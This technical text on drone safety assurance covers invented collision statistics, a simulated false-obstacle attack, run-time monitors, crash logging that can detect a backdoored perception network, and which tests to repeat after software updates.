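*A Dynamic Assurance Framework* uses PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of an outcome from a model of possible states and the chances of moving between them. An invented example shows why the latest battery reading matters. A drone has two stretches left to fly, each of which uses 10% of its battery in calm air or 15% in a headwind. Each stretch has a 30% chance of a headwind, independently of the other. With 26% charge left, the drone runs out only if it meets two headwinds, and the probability of that is 9%. With 24% left, one headwind is enough to drain the battery, so the probability of running out rises to 51%.

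Before the flight, a claim about the battery might be that the drone will have enough charge to get home. The framework lets new readings weaken that claim during the flight, so the operator can shorten the survey before the battery gets too low. This works because the drone can measure its charge, but a network that has missed a cable may produce no unusual reading.

### A worked example with thin cables

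This example and its figures are invented. An operator wants the delivery drone to serve every garden in a town, including those with overhead cables, and to approach each one low, at 15 m/s. The earlier calculation for uninspected gardens allowed at most one failure in 4,000 dangerous encounters with a cable.

The team runs 2,000 ordinary deliveries in simulation. It then runs 200 dangerous encounters with thin cables at 15 m/s and another 200 at 7 m/s. Each encounter has a different cable and background.

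| Test | Collisions | Measured rate | Highest rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deliveries | 0 of 2,000 | 0% | 0.15% |
| Thin cables at 15 m/s | 14 of 200 | 7% | About 11% |
| Thin cables at 7 m/s | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | About 2.4% |

The first row is weak evidence about cables, because at the earlier rate of one dangerous cable per 100 deliveries, the 2,000 runs include only about 20. A drone that hit 7% of dangerous cables would still have a 23% chance of avoiding all 20.

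Slowing down clearly helps. If speed made no difference, 15 collisions would split this unevenly in favour of the slower flights only about once in 2,000 times. But the claim still fails, because the collision rate at 7 m/s could be as high as 2.4%, and the limit is one in 4,000, or 0.025%. More runs are unlikely to show that the drone meets the limit, because if it did, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing even one collision in 200 encounters.

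The team therefore excludes gardens with cables. An inspector may still overlook a cable, but excluding these gardens makes dangerous encounters much rarer. The earlier calculation for inspected gardens allowed one failure in 40 (2.5%), and the result at 7 m/s just meets that limit. One more collision would have raised the upper bound to about 3.1%, and the claim would have failed again. The simulated images may also be too clean, so the team decides to descend at 3 m/s and to treat the result as a reason to test further.

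According to the logs, in 12 of the 14 collisions at 15 m/s the network detected the cable too late for the drone to stop, as expected from the stopping formula. In the other two, and in the one collision at 7 m/s, it detected the cable in time, but the drone turned and the cable left the camera's view. The map then deleted the cable and the drone flew back into it, a fault that slowing down doesn't fix.

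The assurance case already contains a subclaim that the drone remembers obstacles, but the team has never tested it with a cable. The team changes the map to keep obstacles for longer and adds a test in which a cable leaves the camera's view. It then runs 200 new encounters with the changed software.

### An attack that gets around the inspection

The team argues in its security case that a false obstacle can delay a delivery but can't cause a crash. To test this, the team simulates 100 inspected gardens, each next to a neighbour's garden with a cable. During each descent, the team feeds the software a false obstacle on the side away from the neighbour's garden. These figures are invented too.

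The drone drifts over the fence in 31 runs and hits the neighbour's cable in 4. The garden inspection was good protection against accidents, but it relied on the drone staying inside the garden, so it doesn't help when an attacker pushes the drone next door.

The team adds a rule that the drone must climb back up the path it came down if going around an obstacle would take it out of the inspected space. The testers then repeat the attack, knowing the new rule and adjusting the false obstacle after each attempt. The drone stays inside the inspected space in all 100 gardens. In 12 of them, a false obstacle above the drone blocks the climb, and the drone hovers until its low battery forces it to land in the garden.

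The original claim was false, so the team replaces it:

*In simulation, an attacker who could create one false obstacle at a time did not push the drone out of the inspected space in 100 gardens. The attacker could stop a delivery and force the drone to land in the garden.*

In the new claim, the team acknowledges that a thief could still get the parcel, and perhaps the drone. The claim also lets the team check on the ground whether a forced landing could hurt anyone there. The test fed false distances directly to the software, so it doesn't show whether someone could create them with a lamp.

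### Conditions for the first flight

The Technology Innovation Institute's *A Testing Framework for E2E Zero Trust, Secure, Resilient, and Safe Autonomous System Platform* divides testing into four phases: individual components, software simulation, hardware in the loop, and real flights. In the software phase, engineers start with the module that directly controls the simulated drone and check that it executes a command. They then add the module that sends it commands, and continue back to the start of the chain. If a test fails after they add a module, the fault is probably in that module or its connection.

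For the delivery drone, the team might require the following before the first flight:

- Somebody outside the development team has reviewed the assurance case, and a named person has accepted each unanswered defeater for this test site.
- The simulator has passed its credibility check for braking and steering.
- The drone's signed software is the version the team tested, and it has run on the real onboard computer at the highest permitted temperature.
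- The safety pilot can cut the motors over a separate radio link and has practised doing so.
- The drone has responded correctly on the ground to a lost link, a lost satellite position and a blocked camera.
- Nobody is within reach of a falling drone.

Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power at height *h* while flying at speed *v* travels this far before it lands:

distance = v × √(2h/g)

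With *g* = 9.8 m/s², a drone falling from 20 m while moving at 7 m/s travels about 14 m horizontally before it lands. If the pilot takes a second to cut the motors, it covers another 7 m first. Wind could carry it further, so the team might keep everyone at least 50 m away. But this distance offers no protection if the drone flies off with its motors running, so the first flights should take place inside a net, and the later ones at an unpopulated site with a geofence that doesn't rely on the main software.

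The team should increase the speed in steps and use a cord that looks like a cable but breaks at a light touch.

| Step | Site | Top speed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Net | 3 m/s | 20 approaches to cords against different backgrounds |
| 2 | Net | 5 m/s | The same |
| 3 | Unpopulated field | 7 m/s | The same |
| 4 | Unpopulated field | 7 m/s on the approach, 3 m/s in the descent | Full deliveries, including failures that the team triggers on purpose |

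The team also needs to agree on stop rules before flying, because after a near miss people may be tempted to blame a gust and carry on. Flights should stop if the drone touches a cord, leaves its planned space, detects a cord at less than the required distance, or fails to record its data. Anyone at the site should be able to stop a flight. The team should resume only when it can explain what happened and has repeated the affected tests in simulation.

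Amazon described similar tests of its MK30 drone in 2025, when the drone had made 5,166 test flights lasting 1,300 hours in total. Engineers used software to stop one of its motors, and disabled its main flight computer to check that the backup took over. They also flew a helicopter at the drone and put up a crane in its path. Testing with deliberate failures can reveal much more than thousands of uneventful flights. But two MK30s hit a crane later that year, so avoiding one test crane doesn't show that the drone can avoid cranes in general.

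### Predictions that a flight can prove wrong

*Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser, 2024) proposes using shared requirements to connect simulated and field tests. The team can go further by recording the simulator's predictions before each set of flights. Otherwise, the team could adjust the simulator afterwards until it matched the flight results, and mistake this for a successful prediction.

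A predicted collision rate is hard to test with a few flights. Suppose the simulator predicts collisions in 0.5% of flights at 7 m/s. Twenty flights without a collision would be consistent with that prediction, but also with any true rate up to about 14%. Two collisions in 20 flights would be strong evidence against the simulator, since the probability of two or more is under 0.5% if the predicted rate is correct. But the team would rather find the error before those collisions happen.

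Measuring detection distance can reveal a simulator error sooner than counting collisions. Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone will first detect the cord from an average of 11 m away, and that distances typically vary by 1 m from flight to flight. The average of 20 independent flights would vary by only about 1/√20, or 0.22 m. If 20 real flights average 10 m, the simulator is almost certainly wrong. The drone may still have stopped in time on every flight, because the stopping formula includes a 3 m margin. In that case, a count of collisions would have missed the error.

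The team would then have to reconsider every claim that relied on the simulated detection distance, including the result of one collision in 200. It could go back to 5 m/s, where the required distance is 6.6 m, while it looks for the cause.

A difference between simulated and real flights may have nothing to do with the network. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, compared simulated and real flights of a drone with a learned controller that helps it resist wind. The drone's orientation differed between the two, which they attribute to a flight mode, used only in the real flights, that turned the drone to face its next waypoint. The controller still seemed to counteract the wind correctly. On a delivery drone, the same difference in orientation could point the cameras away from a cable.

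Coursey and colleagues also applied neural networks trained on simulated flights to the real data. Large errors showed where along the route the real drone had behaved differently from the simulated one, so engineers know where to start looking.

### Run-time monitors and how they fail

A run-time monitor lets a team fly software that it can't fully verify. Usually, a complex controller flies the drone while the monitor checks for danger. If the drone is heading for danger, the monitor hands control to a simpler controller that the team has tested more thoroughly. *SOTER* (2018) describes a programming framework for this and applies it to a surveillance drone that must never hit an obstacle or crash with a flat battery. It reports tests in simulation and on real drones.

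*The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor that combines data from several sensors to estimate where the drone is likely to go, then calculates the probability that the drone will enter a forbidden area. Depending on the result, the monitor lets the drone continue, requests more data or orders a change of course. Duracz and colleagues warn that the monitor can use a lot of computing power, and that false alarms can make a stable system unstable.

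A monitor also has to act while the simpler controller can still prevent the crash. At 7 m/s, the drone needs 9.2 m to stop, according to the stopping formula. If the monitor checks every 0.2 s, the drone may travel another 1.4 m before the monitor reacts, so it must intervene when the cable is 10.6 m away. It can't do that if it relies on a network that detects the cable from 10 m.

Returning control to the main controller can also cause trouble. If the simpler controller backs away from a cable and the monitor immediately switches back, the main controller may fly towards the cable again, and the drone could go back and forth until its battery runs low. The monitor should wait to switch back until the drone is well clear and has a different route.

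False alarms may be the most serious problem. Suppose a monitor wrongly orders an emergency landing on one delivery in 100, and one in 200 of these landings ends in a crash. That makes one crash per 20,000 deliveries. Suppose also that, in inspected gardens, a drone meets a dangerous cable on one delivery in 10,000 and hits one in 200 of these cables. That makes one cable strike per 2 million deliveries, so the monitor would cause 100 crashes for every cable strike it could prevent. A gentler first response, such as stopping to hover, would avoid most of these crashes.

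Neogi, Young and Dill (2022), of NASA, write that a monitor and its response must together guarantee that the aircraft stays in a safe state or returns to one. This is hard to guarantee if the response is to land somewhere nobody has inspected. They suggest weighing the cost, time and uncertainty of verifying the monitor and its response against those of a conventional design. If proving that the emergency landing is safe would take more work than improving obstacle avoidance, the monitor may not be worth adding.

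The team should test the monitor by planting faults and count its false alarms in ordinary runs. The team also has to simulate the whole response to each false alarm, because that response can cause a crash, as it did in the mine tests by Proma and colleagues.

### Recording enough to explain a crash

The drone's log should include data that public accident records usually lack, such as the camera images and the network's outputs. It should also include the software version, the monitor's calculations (even when it didn't intervene), the onboard computer's temperature and the position from each source.

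An HD camera recording uncompressed video at ten frames a second produces about 62 MB per second, or 37 GB in a ten-minute flight. Compression saves space but may erase a thin cable, so the drone should keep the original images from before and after each alert. It can also send a short summary by radio in case nobody recovers the aircraft. Ten 50-byte messages a second use only 4 kilobits per second.

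The task is harder if the network keeps learning in flight, because the version that crashed differs from the copy on the ground. Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues at Georgia Tech address this in *FIRA* (2026). Their method has three stages:

1. Before the flight, it maps how the drone's software modules send data to one another, and which groups of values in the network have the most influence on each output.
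2. During the flight, the drone sends back selected data and the latest weights from the most influential groups. In one test it sent 70 of 960 groups.
3. After a crash, the method finds the first abnormal motor command and traces it back through the modules. If the network was involved, investigators add the latest weights to their own copy and check it for a backdoor.

The researchers tested this on 48 simulated crashes during obstacle avoidance, landing, navigation and target following. In the obstacle-avoidance attack, someone puts a special marking on objects below the flight path. The distance sensor correctly reports a clear path while the camera records the marking, so the network learns to associate the marking with safety. The drone may then fly into an obstacle with the same marking.

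The method correctly attributed 46 of the 48 crashes (95.8%) to the network. In one of the two failures, the radio link was too slow to send enough of the network, so the method found some of the poisoned outputs but not the one that caused the crash. In the other, the drone sent more data, but most of the extra came from normal parts of the network and obscured the signs of poisoning. The method succeeded in that scenario when the drone sent either less or more data.

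However, a poisoned network caused every crash in the test, so a method that always identified the network as the cause would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often Huang and colleagues' method would wrongly attribute a crash to a healthy network when the cause was wind or a broken motor. The 48 crashes also aren't independent cases, because they came from 16 combinations of autopilot software and failure, each with three radio speeds.

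The delivery team can avoid much of this problem by not letting the network learn in flight. Investigators then need only the version number to get an exact copy.

### What to retest after an update

Every change to the drone removes support for some claims in the assurance case, so the team should decide in advance which tests to repeat.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New network weights | Image tests for each condition, cable encounters, attacks, timing on the onboard computer, and the monitor's success rate on missed cables |
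| New camera or lens | All of the above, plus the simulator's credibility check |
| New confidence threshold | Missed, late and false detections, and encounters with two obstacles |
| New monitor or emergency response | Planted faults, false alarms and emergency landings |
| New height-sensor software | Landings, mid-air shutdowns, and every kind of weather in the operating domain |

The monitor is easy to overlook when only the network has changed. The new network will miss different cables, so the monitor's success rate on the old network's misses may not apply.

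The team should also compare the old and new versions of the network on the same scenes. Suppose the old network fails in 10 of 2,000 scenes and the new one fails in 6. The update may have fixed nine failures and introduced five new ones. If those five all involve white cables, the update has created a new weakness. The team should investigate it, then make a few flights in the net before returning to the field.

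Software can help keep the argument up to date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a system that generates evidence for the assurance case from formal models, and demonstrates it on a robot that inspects for nuclear radiation. Such a system makes it harder to leave an old result in the case by mistake, but it can't add a test that nobody has thought of.

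The argument may also need to change even if the software hasn't. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) propose using safety measurements from operation to revise the original risk assessment. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. The delivery team could likewise revise its assumption that inspectors miss a dangerous cable on only one delivery in 10,000.

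Suppose the drones detect and avoid three such cables in their first 2,000 deliveries. If the assumption were right, the chance of finding three or more would be only about 0.1%. At the measured rate of one cable in about 670 deliveries, the limit on failures tightens from one in 40 encounters to one in 600. The simulated result of one collision in 200 exceeds that limit, so it no longer supports the claim. Even though no drone has hit anything, the team has to stop deliveries until it improves the inspections or the drone.
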